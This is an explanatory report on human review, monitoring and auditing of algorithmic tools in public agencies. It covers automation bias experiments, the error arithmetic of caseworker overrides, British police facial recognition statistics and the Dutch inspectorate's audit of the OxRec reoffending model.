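The professionals fell into three groups of similar size. One had no AI support, one received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and one from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

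Despite that warning, people followed the fair and generic AI equally often. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead, and Italians were also at a disadvantage. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

People did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but on average those with AI support earned no more than those without it. Although the reviewers ignored a lot of useful advice, their choices still reflected some of the discrimination.

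The study offers less support for selective adherence. Professionals who preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but this preference had the same influence whether or not they had an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They said they would put their company's interests before their own views on fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The task was artificial and the payments were small, so the 55% is weak evidence of how often a caseworker would follow a benefits tool.

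*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort is more useful to the benefits office, because the office can make payslips load faster more easily than it can change caseworkers' attitudes.

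*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets changed their judgement much less often than the public after receiving advice. Their decisions to change depended on information about how far they could trust the source, such as its training, error rates and testing, rather than on whether it was a human or a machine. Neither factor significantly affected the public's decisions. A tool's measured error rate may therefore be more useful to caseworkers with professional training than to laypeople.

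### When review adds errors

A reviewer can overturn correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 8% are wrong, a somewhat higher error rate than that of the benefits office's tool. Reviewers overturn 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Recommendations | Overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
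| Wrong | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Right | 9,200 | 460 | 460 |
| Total | 10,000 | 780 | 940 |

The reviewers correct 320 errors but make 460 new ones, so the total rises from 800 to 940. This happens even though they are eight times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, because there are more than eleven times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

The break-even point follows from the same figures. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn. For every recommendation, review removes *c* × *p* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *p*). It reduces errors only if

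*f* < *c* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With these figures, review reduces errors only if reviewers overturn fewer than 320 of the 9,200 correct recommendations, or about 3.5% (0.4 × 0.08 / 0.92). More than half of all overrides therefore have to be correct, and here only 41% are (320 of 780).

The limit gets tighter as the tool improves. If only 1% of its recommendations were wrong and reviewers still caught 40% of those errors, they could overturn no more than 0.4% of the correct recommendations before review added more errors than it removed. An agency that switches to a better model without changing its review could therefore find that a review that used to reduce errors now adds them.

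Which outputs people review also matters. The benefits office's tool recommends 3,000 refusals, 300 of them wrong, and 7,000 approvals, 200 of them wrong. At the same 40% catch rate, reviewers can wrongly overturn up to 4.4% of correct refusals before they add more errors than they remove, but only 1.2% of correct approvals. Extra caseworker time would do more good on the refusals.

These calculations give every error equal weight. If the office considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval, the limit for reviewing refusals rises from 4.4% to 13.3%.

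A second reviewer doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose two people independently review each of the 10,000 recommendations, and each person overturns 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If either can overturn a recommendation alone, together they overturn 64% of the wrong ones but also almost 10% of the right ones, and errors rise to 1,185. If both must agree, they overturn only 16% of the wrong ones but just 0.25% of the right ones, and errors fall to 695. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches lets either person block a match, so it catches more wrong matches but loses more correct ones. That is reasonable when the next step might be an arrest.

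Both results assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two caseworkers who see the same misleading income figure on screen will probably make the same mistake.

### Measuring how well reviewers do

An office knows how many recommendations its caseworkers overturn, but it doesn't usually know which recommendations were wrong. It can deliberately insert some wrong ones and measure what share the caseworkers catch. In airport X-ray screening, software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into scans at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they missed one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests the same method for keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert.

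The benefits office could take old applications whose correct outcome it has established, change the names and attach a wrong recommendation to each. It would mix 200 of them into the ordinary work over several months and make sure they triggered no letters or payment changes. Caseworkers should know that the office does this, but not which cases are tests. If they catch 80 of the 200, the estimated catch rate is 40%, and the true rate probably lies between 33% and 47%.

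Errors planted to test whether caseworkers catch them should resemble those the office has found in real cases, because some are harder to spot than others. A wrong recommendation based on misclassified back pay, for example, is harder to spot than one based on a missing income figure. Planting too many errors can also make caseworkers more suspicious than usual.

The office can re-examine a random sample of overrides to estimate how many correct recommendations caseworkers wrongly override, which planted errors don't measure. Suppose experienced staff look at 200 of the 780 overrides and find that 82 (41%) were correct. The true share probably lies between about 34% and 48%. Even the upper end is below half, so the office could conclude that the review was adding more errors than it removed, without knowing the tool's error rate. It could then check the 118 incorrect overrides for a cause,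 such as a rule that caseworkers had misunderstood.

To measure how strongly the tool influences its reviewers, the office can have a second caseworker decide a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the first caseworkers accept the recommendation in 96% of these cases, but the second caseworkers reach the same outcome as the tool in only 88%, the recommendation has evidently changed some decisions, though possibly for the better. A panel that doesn't know which caseworker made which decision can then settle the cases where the two disagree. If the panel usually sides with the caseworkers who hadn't seen the recommendation, the first caseworkers are deferring too much to the tool.

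Time per case is easy to collect because the logs already contain it. If an experienced colleague needs four minutes to read a file and half of all refusals take less than one minute, nobody has read those files properly. Logs of which documents a caseworker opened are better evidence. Long times are weaker evidence of how carefully a file was read, since the software may be slow or the caseworker may have taken a break. If an office sets a minimum time, caseworkers will probably leave files open until it has passed.

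The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn, is the easiest figure to obtain and to misread. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong 5% of the time, the officers might have corrected every mistake, or they might have missed them all and changed correct recommendations instead. For example, when 800 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, three groups of reviewers with the same override rate can have very different results.

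| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations overturned | Right recommendations overturned | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 640 | 140 | 7.8% | 300 |
| As in the example above | 320 | 460 | 7.8% | 940 |
| Overturning at random | 62 | 718 | 7.8% | 1,456 |

An override rate close to zero is a reason to look more closely, especially if the tool has known errors, and a sudden fall may mean that caseworkers have stopped reading the cases. The EDPS checklist pairs override frequency with the error detection rate, which can be measured by planting errors. Setting a minimum override rate would be a mistake, because a caseworker who was falling short could meet it by refusing people who were entitled to payment.

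## Monitoring a system while it is in use

A caseworker who reviews one application at a time may never notice that a tool recommends twice as many refusals as it did in spring, so somebody has to track the totals. For high-impact systems in US federal agencies, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data and the setting in which staff use it. Agencies also need a plan for taking a system out of use when it performs badly. The memorandum gives no figures, so each agency has to decide what to measure and what level of performance is unacceptable.

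### A plan for the benefits office

A plan for the benefits office's two tools could look like this. The normal values are invented, but a real office could take them from its first year of records.

| What the office measures | How often | What triggers action | Who gets the alarm | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: claims without an income figure | Daily | More than 2% (normally 0.5%) | Data manager | Keep those claims out of the tool |
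| Outputs: number of flags | Monthly | Under 357 or over 476 (normally 417) | System owner | Suspend the tool |
| Errors: wrong refusals among 100 that senior staff recheck | Monthly | 14 or more (normally 6) | System owner | Suspend the tool |
| Delays: how long a flag holds up payment | Weekly | Half of cases take over 20 days | Head of investigations | Release the waiting payments |
| Complaints and successful appeals | Monthly | Five with the same cause | Complaints manager | Order a search for similar cases |
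| Outcomes by group: correct claims flagged | Quarterly | A gap larger than the office has agreed to accept | Head of compliance | Suspend the tool |
| Missed errors: random check of unflagged claims | Yearly | An estimate above 2,500 | System owner | Change the threshold or retrain the tool |

The office receives about 8,333 claims a month and normally flags 5% of them, or 417. Even if nothing changes, that number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 20 (the square root of 8,333 × 0.05 × 0.95). The office sets its limits for the monthly number of flags three standard deviations either side of 417, so the number would cross them by chance alone about once in 370 months.

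Narrower limits detect a fault sooner but cause more false alarms. With 20 such measures, the office makes 240 checks a year. With limits at three standard deviations, it can expect a false alarm about every 18 months. At two, it can expect 11 a year, enough that staff may stop taking them seriously. Real claims also vary with the seasons, so the office should check its calculated limits against data from earlier years.

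Under this plan, the system owner can suspend a tool without asking anyone, but only the head of compliance can restore it, after reviewing the cause of the fault and the results of a new test. It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, because investigators can spend a week on claims chosen by the old method, whereas a faulty tool flags another 20 people every working day. The office therefore needs to keep the old method usable.

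### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes a system perform differently. For example, a model trained on traffic patterns from 2019 would have predicted traffic poorly in 2020, when the roads were much emptier.

A common statistic for detecting drift is the population stability index, which banks use to check their credit scores. The office divides the scores into bands and compares the share of claims in each band with the share in an earlier period. For each band it calculates

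(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the results. The index is zero if nothing has moved.

| Score | Last year | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| 2% to under 6% | 30% | 34% | 0.005 |
| 6% to under 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.014 |
| 10% or more (flagged) | 5% | 8% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.051 |

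By convention, an index below 0.1 means the scores are stable, and one above 0.25 means a large shift. The index here is 0.051, so an analyst who followed the convention would do nothing, even though the tool now flags 8% of claims instead of 5%, or about 250 more people a month. The index changes little because few claims are near the threshold. The alarm on the number of flags would detect this change at once. The index is better for detecting shifts among low scores that leave the number of flags unchanged.

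Neither measure shows whether the tool has become worse. The tool may flag more claims this month because more claims really are wrong, in which case the office wants the extra flags. The tool can also become worse while the index stays near zero. If parliament decided that rent from a lodger counts as income, claimants would fill in the same forms and get the same scores, but thousands of claims with lodgers would now be wrong, and the tool was not trained to detect them. To discover this, the office has to find out which claims were actually wrong.

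### Errors that stay out of sight

Evidence about errors often arrives late. The cleaner the office refused on 12 March could wait until 16 July for an answer to an objection, and in those 18 weeks the tool would make about 3,500 more recommendations. Many people who are wrongly refused never object. A tool that predicts reoffending within two years takes even longer to check, because the two years must pass before anyone knows whether a prediction was right.

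Other errors are found only if someone looks for them. In the earlier example, 24% of flagged claims contained a serious error. Suppose that a year later investigators find serious errors in 30% of flagged claims, or 1,500 of 5,000. The office can't conclude from this that the tool has improved, because investigators checked only the claims it flagged. The other 95,000 claims might contain 500 serious errors or 5,000.

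The office therefore draws 1,000 unflagged claims at random and investigates them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Investigators find 20 wrong claims, or 2%. If the same share of all 95,000 unflagged claims is wrong, the tool missed about 1,900 errors. Because 20 is a small number, the true figure could be from roughly 1,200 to 2,900.

Adding the 1,500 errors the tool found brings the estimated total to about 3,400, of which the tool caught 44%. The tool probably finds under half of all errors, although the range for this estimate is 34% to 56%. In the earlier example it caught 40% (1,200 of 3,000), which falls within that range, so the office can't be sure that the tool has become better at finding errors. A larger number of wrong claims may explain part of the rise from 24% to 30%. To halve the width of the range, the office would have to check about 4,000 claims instead of 1,000.

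A random sample also provides data on claims the tool did not select for investigation. If the supplier retrains the tool only on the claims it selected, the new version will have almost no data on other kinds of claim and would keep missing the lodgers.

### Is it fair to investigate people at random?

Random checks provide the only estimate of what the tool misses, but they uncover fewer errors than checks of flagged claims. If each check takes three hours, 1,000 random checks would occupy nearly two investigators for a year and uncover 20 errors. The same investigators would find 300 errors in 1,000 flagged claims. A manager judged by the number of errors found would therefore cancel the random checks first.

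The office could save some effort by taking more of the sample from claims just below the threshold, where errors are more common, and correcting for this in the calculation. But it would then check fewer of the claims that the tool rates as safe, where a new kind of error is most likely to go unnoticed.

The stronger objection is that the office looked into the finances of the 980 people in the sample whose claims were correct, without reason to suspect them. However, random selection treats claimants more equally than the tool does. Everyone with an unflagged claim has the same chance of a check, about 1 in 95, whereas 3,500 people with correct claims faced an investigation because they resembled people whose claims were wrong.

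The office can make the checks less of a burden by starting with documents it already has, continuing to pay people during the check, and telling them afterwards that they were chosen at random. It can't make the checks much less thorough, because investigators would then miss errors and the estimate would be too low. For the same reason, investigators shouldn't know which cases came from the random sample. The office also needs a legal basis for checking people it doesn't suspect, which parliament could provide in the law on the benefit.

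### What British police publish about live facial recognition

Some British police forces publish a record of every use of live facial recognition. Cameras film passers-by, and software scores how closely each face matches those on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a score reaches the threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has a row for each deployment of live facial recognition in London. On 14 May in Brixton, for example, the cameras ran for 7 hours and 20 minutes, with 17,585 images on the watchlist and a threshold of 0.64. They scanned an estimated 39,729 faces, and the system produced 25 alerts, all of which the police confirmed as correct. Officers made 15 arrests, took other action in two cases and took no action in eight.

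The rows from 6 January to 16 October 2026 total 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, of which 17 were false. The force divides false alerts by faces seen, which gives a rate of 0.0004%, or one in about 270,000. A passer-by who isn't on the watchlist would want to know this rate. An officer about to stop somebody needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is 0.6%, or one in about 170.

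The share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert can differ greatly from the share of alerts that are false, even on a single day. On 9 January in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.01%, but one of the nine alerts, or 11%, was false. Mixing up the two rates also makes reports hard to compare. South West Londoner describes a fall in false alerts from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, while BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's own 2025 figure as 0.0003%. South West Londoner's figures must be shares of alerts.

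A trial at London railway stations shows why a force should publish its false alert rate both per face scanned and per alert. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. The trial's false alert rate per face was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but its only alert was false. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the total later passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000.

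### How the threshold and the watchlist change the rate

The published records can't show what would happen at another threshold, because the Metropolitan Police used 0.64 at every deployment. To find out, the police need a test in which somebody knows who walked past. In 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, joined the crowds at five real deployments. Testers asked each volunteer to walk past the cameras ten times and scanned a barcode on their badge each time, which let the testers count how often the software missed someone on the watchlist.

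The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same videos to test Corsight's software. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. It gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who weren't on the list when the list held 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 when it held 1,800, because every extra image adds another chance of an accidental resemblance. At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate for the worst-affected group was more than one in 1,000. At 61 or above, there were no false alerts in the test, but as with the benefits tool, raising the threshold increases the number of misses.

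The Metropolitan Police use software from another company, NEC. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test by the laboratory found that, at a threshold of 0.6, the software would falsely match one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The force's list now has about 18,000 images, which would raise the rate to roughly one in 3,300. At that rate, scanning 4.65 million faces would have led to about 1,400 false alerts, not 17. The comparison is rough because streets differ from tests, but it shows how much a change from 0.6 to 0.64 can affect the number of false alerts.

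The NEC software made no false matches in the test at a threshold of 0.64, and ID Tech concluded that this "completely eliminated" the possibility of demographic bias. But the test involved only a few thousand walks past a camera, too few to reveal an error that happens once in 270,000 faces. The software did make such errors on the street. Eight of the ten false alerts in the force's 2025 report involved Black people, though the force considered the number too small to be meaningful.

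College of Policing guidance, which the National Physical Laboratory used as a benchmark, suggests that false alerts should stay below one in 1,000 in most situations. That limit is far too high to use as an alarm threshold, because the Metropolitan Police could have had 4,650 false alerts this year and still met it. An alarm based on the force's own record would be more useful. The force averages just under two false alerts a month, and chance alone would produce six or more in only about one month in 100, so six in a month would be a good reason to look for a fault.

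The watchlist also needs monitoring. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a watchlist of 2,823 images for a deployment in the city centre on 8 December 2025 and 9,233 for one four days later. If the match threshold stayed the same, the risk of a false alert for each passer-by more than tripled. The register has no column for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the force adjusted it.

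### What the deployment records cannot show

These records don't include the number of people on the watchlist who walked past without causing an alert. The police don't know that number, just as the benefits office doesn't know how many unflagged claims are wrong. The 89% test result is a poor substitute because it applies to one company's software on bright summer days, and even then the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. In Eccles in June 2026, the Manchester cameras captured only 151 faces because of very bad weather.

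A force could estimate its misses by repeating the volunteers' test on a small scale. If it added photographs of ten officers to the list at every deployment and had those officers walk past the cameras in ordinary clothes, 295 deployments would produce 2,950 known passes, spread over all seasons and places. The force would have to leave the test alerts out of its published totals.

The London table also leaves out the ethnicity of the people who caused alerts, whether officers stopped the 17 people the software wrongly matched, and how long any stops lasted. It doesn't define "no action", which after a correct alert could mean that the person was obeying the conditions of a court order or that officers lost sight of them in the crowd.

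Some rows in the police forces' facial recognition figures contain mistakes. For Bromley on 29 September, the Metropolitan Police list seven alerts but zero true alerts and zero false alerts. For Uxbridge on 1 October, they give a false alert rate of 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times higher. Manchester's rate for 7 November 2025 is about ten times too high. These mistakes hardly affect the totals, and outsiders can find them because the forces publish the underlying numbers. But they suggest that somebody types in the rates by hand and nobody checks them. Calculating the rates with a spreadsheet formula would solve this.

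### Reporting incidents

A monitoring plan covers only the problems its designers thought of, so an agency also needs a way for staff to report incidents, meaning events in which a system harmed someone or nearly did. The cleaner's refusal would count as one. A useful report would state what happened, which version of the tool was running, how many other people the same fault may have affected, what the office has done and whom it has told. Telling other offices matters because they may use the same tax file and also be counting back pay as regular income.

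Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn for some time of bias in the police's facial recognition software. Forces across the country use the software to search the Police National Database for faces that match an image, such as a still from a security camera. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the "historical bias" only the week before. She called this disappointing, since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data. Regular contact was evidently no substitute for a duty to report known faults by a fixed date.

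Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory benefits tool could be covered even if nobody was physically hurt. A deployer that discovers a serious incident has to inform the provider and the authority. The American memorandum's seven minimum practices include no equivalent duty.

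Incident counts can be a misleading measure of how well a system is working. An office that makes reporting easy will record more incidents than one whose staff fear blame, so a rise after a training course may mean that staff are reporting more of the problems they see. If managers set a target for fewer incidents, staff will probably report fewer, even if just as many occur.

### How monitoring fails

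An alarm is useless if it goes to a shared mailbox, or to an analyst who can't stop the tool and doesn't know who can. The British regulator audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. One of the main demands was clear senior oversight (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The benefits office can test its own arrangements by sending a false alarm on a Friday afternoon and timing how long someone with authority takes to respond.

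An office can also monitor the wrong measures. Case times come straight from the logs, so many offices will have plenty of figures on speed and few on correctness. Suppose caseworkers stop opening payslips. The average time per application falls from 12 minutes to 7, the backlog shrinks, and a manager who sees only those figures will think the team is doing well. The monthly recheck of 100 refusals would reveal the problem, although it is slower and more expensive than collecting case times.

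If an office changes a system without testing it again, it goes on relying on evidence about a system it no longer uses. The change can be as small as a new threshold, a longer watchlist or an update from the supplier. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping numbered versions of thresholds, of the conditions that trigger an alarm and of the procedures for overriding the system. An analyst who sees the number of flags jump in May can then check whether somebody changed a setting in April.

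Essex Police relied from the outset on a test of the wrong system. The force uses Corsight's facial recognition software, but the threshold of 0.6 it had cited came from tests of another supplier's product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each company calculates similarity in its own way, so a threshold for one product can't be applied to another. The force later stopped its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Two studies then tested the Corsight software, and Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes their results at different thresholds as an important basis for choosing the force's own threshold.

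## Auditing a system after it has been used

Monitoring depends on measures that somebody chose in advance, so it can miss a fault that was there from the first day. An auditor can go back to the beginning and check whether the system ever did what its owner believed. The work usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose the system.
2. Fix the criteria.
3. Collect the documents, code, version history and data.
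4. Check the software against the model that the agency approved.
5. Run the system again.
6. Compare its predictions with what happened.
7. Interview the people who use it.
8. Let the audited body respond.
9. Report the findings and recommendations.

The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate took most of these steps between January and October 2025, when it investigated how the probation service predicts reoffending. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, describes the method in enough detail for an outsider to see how the inspectors found the faults in OxRec and how far their conclusions apply.

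### Choosing the system and collecting the evidence

The inspectorate first asked the probation service, which consists of three organisations, for a list of its algorithms. The service listed seven. Two match offenders with community service or forensic care, and one screens for a mild intellectual disability. The inspectors chose the other four, which predict reoffending, because officers have to use them and the results reach the courts. The service ran one of these, OxRec, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, for suspects as well as convicted offenders. The other three, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, apply only to men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

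An auditor should settle the criteria before seeing any results, because almost any tool meets some standard and fails another. The inspectorate used a framework it had published in January 2025, which covers human control, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, discrimination and governance. It found the worst faults through a simple check under technical robustness, which tested whether the software gave the same results as the published model.

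The inspectors collected the scientific papers behind the model, the source code and the functional design, which tells programmers what to build. They also read the version history, which showed that the software had been wrong since the service started using it in 2018. The code alone would have shown only that it was wrong in 2025.

A missing document can also be a finding. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for tools that profile people in this way. The service had carried out one for its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment didn't mention the algorithms.

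### Checking the software against the model

An officer enters 13 of a person's characteristics into OxRec, including age, sex, previous violence and drug use. For each answer, the software adds a number, called a parameter, to the person's score. A formula turns the score into a probability of reoffending. The probability of any new offence within two years counts as low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above 50%. For a violent offence, the limits are 10% and 30%.

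People who have been in prison reoffend more often than other offenders, so the Dutch version has a separate formula for each group. The inspectorate's report doesn't print them, but Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, do. For any offence within two years, they are:

- released prisoners: risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × score)
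- everyone else: risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × score)

The inspectors found three faults in the code. The programmers had swapped the two formulas. They had treated people held for less than six months as if they had never been in prison. They had also given drug use a parameter of 0.512 in the calculation for general reoffending, instead of the published model's 0.571.

Suppose a man who misuses drugs leaves prison after a year, and his correct score is 0. The wrong drug parameter lowers it by 0.059. This example ignores the parameter for time in prison, which only the prisoners' formula uses.

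| Software | Score | Formula | Risk | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Prisoners | 55.5% | High |
| Wrong drug parameter only | −0.059 | Prisoners | 53.7% | High |
| Swapped formulas only | 0 | Everyone else | 43.9% | Medium |
| Both faults | −0.059 | Everyone else | 42.4% | Medium |

The drug parameter does little damage by itself. In the prisoners' formula it lowers the result by at most 1.9 percentage points, so it changes the category only for people close to a limit, such as someone who gets 49.2% instead of 51%. The swap matters much more, and for people who were never in prison it raises the result instead of lowering it. If this man had received a community sentence, the software would have put him at 53.7% instead of the correct 43.9%.

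The two formulas give closer results for violent offences. A score of 0 gives 21.9% for prisoners and 18.3% for everyone else, both of which are medium risk.

The swap made the fault with short prison terms harmless. The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, but because the formulas were swapped, it applied the prisoner formula to them, which was correct. Fixing only the swap would have introduced a new error for all of them.

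### A Swedish model for Dutch suspects

Even without these coding faults, OxRec would have been a poor fit. Developers at the University of Oxford trained it on data from 37,100 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also uses it for suspects who have not been convicted. Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) had warned in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* that accuracy would probably fall as prison populations became less like Sweden's.

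The developers tested the model on 15,401 Dutch offenders from 2011 and 2012 before the service adopted it. For violent offences, the two-year AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people, fell from 0.76 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. The Swedish one-year figure was 0.75.

The Dutch test also showed that the predictions were far too high. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended in some way, against 59% of the Swedish ones. The developers therefore recalibrated the model, which produced the separate Dutch formulas. Recalibration corrected the average prediction but kept the relative weights of the characteristics from Sweden, so it couldn't improve the model's ranking of people within each group.

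The inputs had changed as well. The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 characteristics differ from the Swedish ones. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work for at least four hours a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children.

Two of the original characteristics are missing. The Dutch data didn't record severe mental disorders such as psychosis, so the developers assumed that nobody had one. This assumption is acceptable when testing a model on a large group in which such disorders are rare, but the service also applies it to individuals. Officers have no field in which to correct it, so a person with psychosis gets a score that is too low. Fazel and colleagues mark this omission only in their formulas for violent offences, so it may not affect the general predictions.

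The service left out immigrant background because using it would have been direct discrimination. It instead gives everyone 30.75% of that parameter, which is the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners. An immigrant background slightly lowered the predicted risk in the Swedish model, so this makes immigrants' scores a little too high and other people's a little too low. The inspectorate preferred retraining the model without the variable, which would have adjusted all the other parameters. The service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 for this, but never did.

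### Does 21% mean one person in five?

To measure the combined effect of the coding faults and the two missing variables, the inspectors took every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. The two probabilities never matched exactly. The table shows how often the difference was large enough to change the category.

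| Prediction | Right category | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

So the category was wrong for about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. As the report's Appendix B makes clear, these are shares of possible combinations of inputs, so they are a poor guide to the share of people misclassified. A tool that got 21 of 100 possible combinations wrong might misclassify 2% of real cases if those 21 described very unusual people, or 60% if they described the most common kinds of offender.

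Public accounts soon dropped this distinction. The inspectorate's own press release, reposted in Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, referred to approximately a quarter of the service's recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the state secretary for justice gave both percentages as shares of "cases". The simulation does not support multiplying 21% by 43,500 to conclude that the service misjudged about 9,000 people a year.

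Real offenders differ a great deal from a list of all combinations. Half of the entries in such a list describe women, but women made up 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the non-prisoners in the Dutch test. The list also contains each of the four lengths of imprisonment equally often, so three-quarters of its prisoners were held for six months or more, compared with 22% of the prisoners in the Dutch test.

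That last difference could change the direction of the error. The inspectors found that the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75% of combinations, and the press reported that it had usually made offenders look less dangerous than they were. But the swap lowers the estimated risk only for people held for six months or more, who numbered 1,962 in the Dutch test. It raises the estimate for people who weren't in prison, who numbered 6,329. In these two groups, the swap would therefore have overstated the risk for about three times as many people as it understated. Other faults pulled in the opposite direction, and today's caseload may look different, so it remains unclear whether most people's scores were too high or too low.

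Another limitation is that the simulation's "correct" version includes immigrant background, so a small part of the measured error comes from leaving out a variable that the service had good reason not to use.

The simulation was still worth doing because it showed that the faults could change categories and mattered less for violent offences. To find the share of people affected, an auditor would have to run both versions on the answers officers entered for real cases.

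### Comparing predictions with what happened

The inspectorate didn't compare the software's predictions with later convictions, which an audit of a predictive tool would normally do, and the service hadn't repeated the developers' test since 2018. OxRec's predictions cover two years, so by 2025 there were several years of predictions to check.

Such a comparison has to separate the groups. Suppose that the published formulas are accurate, and that 1,000 people held for six months or more and 1,000 people who were never in prison all score 0.

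| Group | Predicted by the software | Actually reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 former prisoners | 439 | 555 |
| 1,000 others | 555 | 439 |
| Total | 994 | 994 |

The tool is wrong by 116 people within each group, whereas chance would rarely move either figure by more than about 30. An auditor who looked only at the total would conclude that the tool was perfectly calibrated.

The AUC would not help with the second group. Everyone who was never in prison is scored with the same wrong formula, which ranks them in the same order as the right one, so the group's AUC would barely change.

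### What the officers were told

How much a wrong score matters depends on what officers do with it, which the code can't show. The inspectors therefore interviewed five officers, studied the training material and asked for figures on how often officers agreed with the tool.

Official guidance presents OxRec as support for the officer's own judgement, and officers may depart from it if they give reasons. However, a training podcast from the service's academy told officers not to push OxRec aside, and that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that when the tool rated someone "low" and the officer thought "medium", the officer could check whether the percentage was only one or two points from the next category and adjust their judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the software's percentages for general reoffending were off by about five points on average,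 so a margin of one or two points meant very little.

The software's design also encouraged officers to agree with the OxRec result. They saw it immediately before they had to enter their final judgement, which created a risk of anchoring, where people stay close to the first number they see. The software automatically copied the result into the report to the court. Officers couldn't see which characteristics had contributed most to a score, so they had little chance of noticing if the score was odd.

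In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. An agreement rate can't show how many officers would have reached the same conclusion without the tool. Some interviewees said that the tool counted as much as their own estimate, that it saved them some thinking, or that it could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their whole assessment and could disagree with the tool. Five interviews are too few to show which attitude is more common. An earlier study by the VU, a university in Amsterdam, found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record influenced officers' final judgement most, though it concluded that the score was not decisive.

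### Hearing the probation service

An audited body should be able to respond before publication, because it may know of a document or explanation the auditor missed. The inspectorate told the service's boards about its first findings in July 2025, and later published the boards' comments on the draft.

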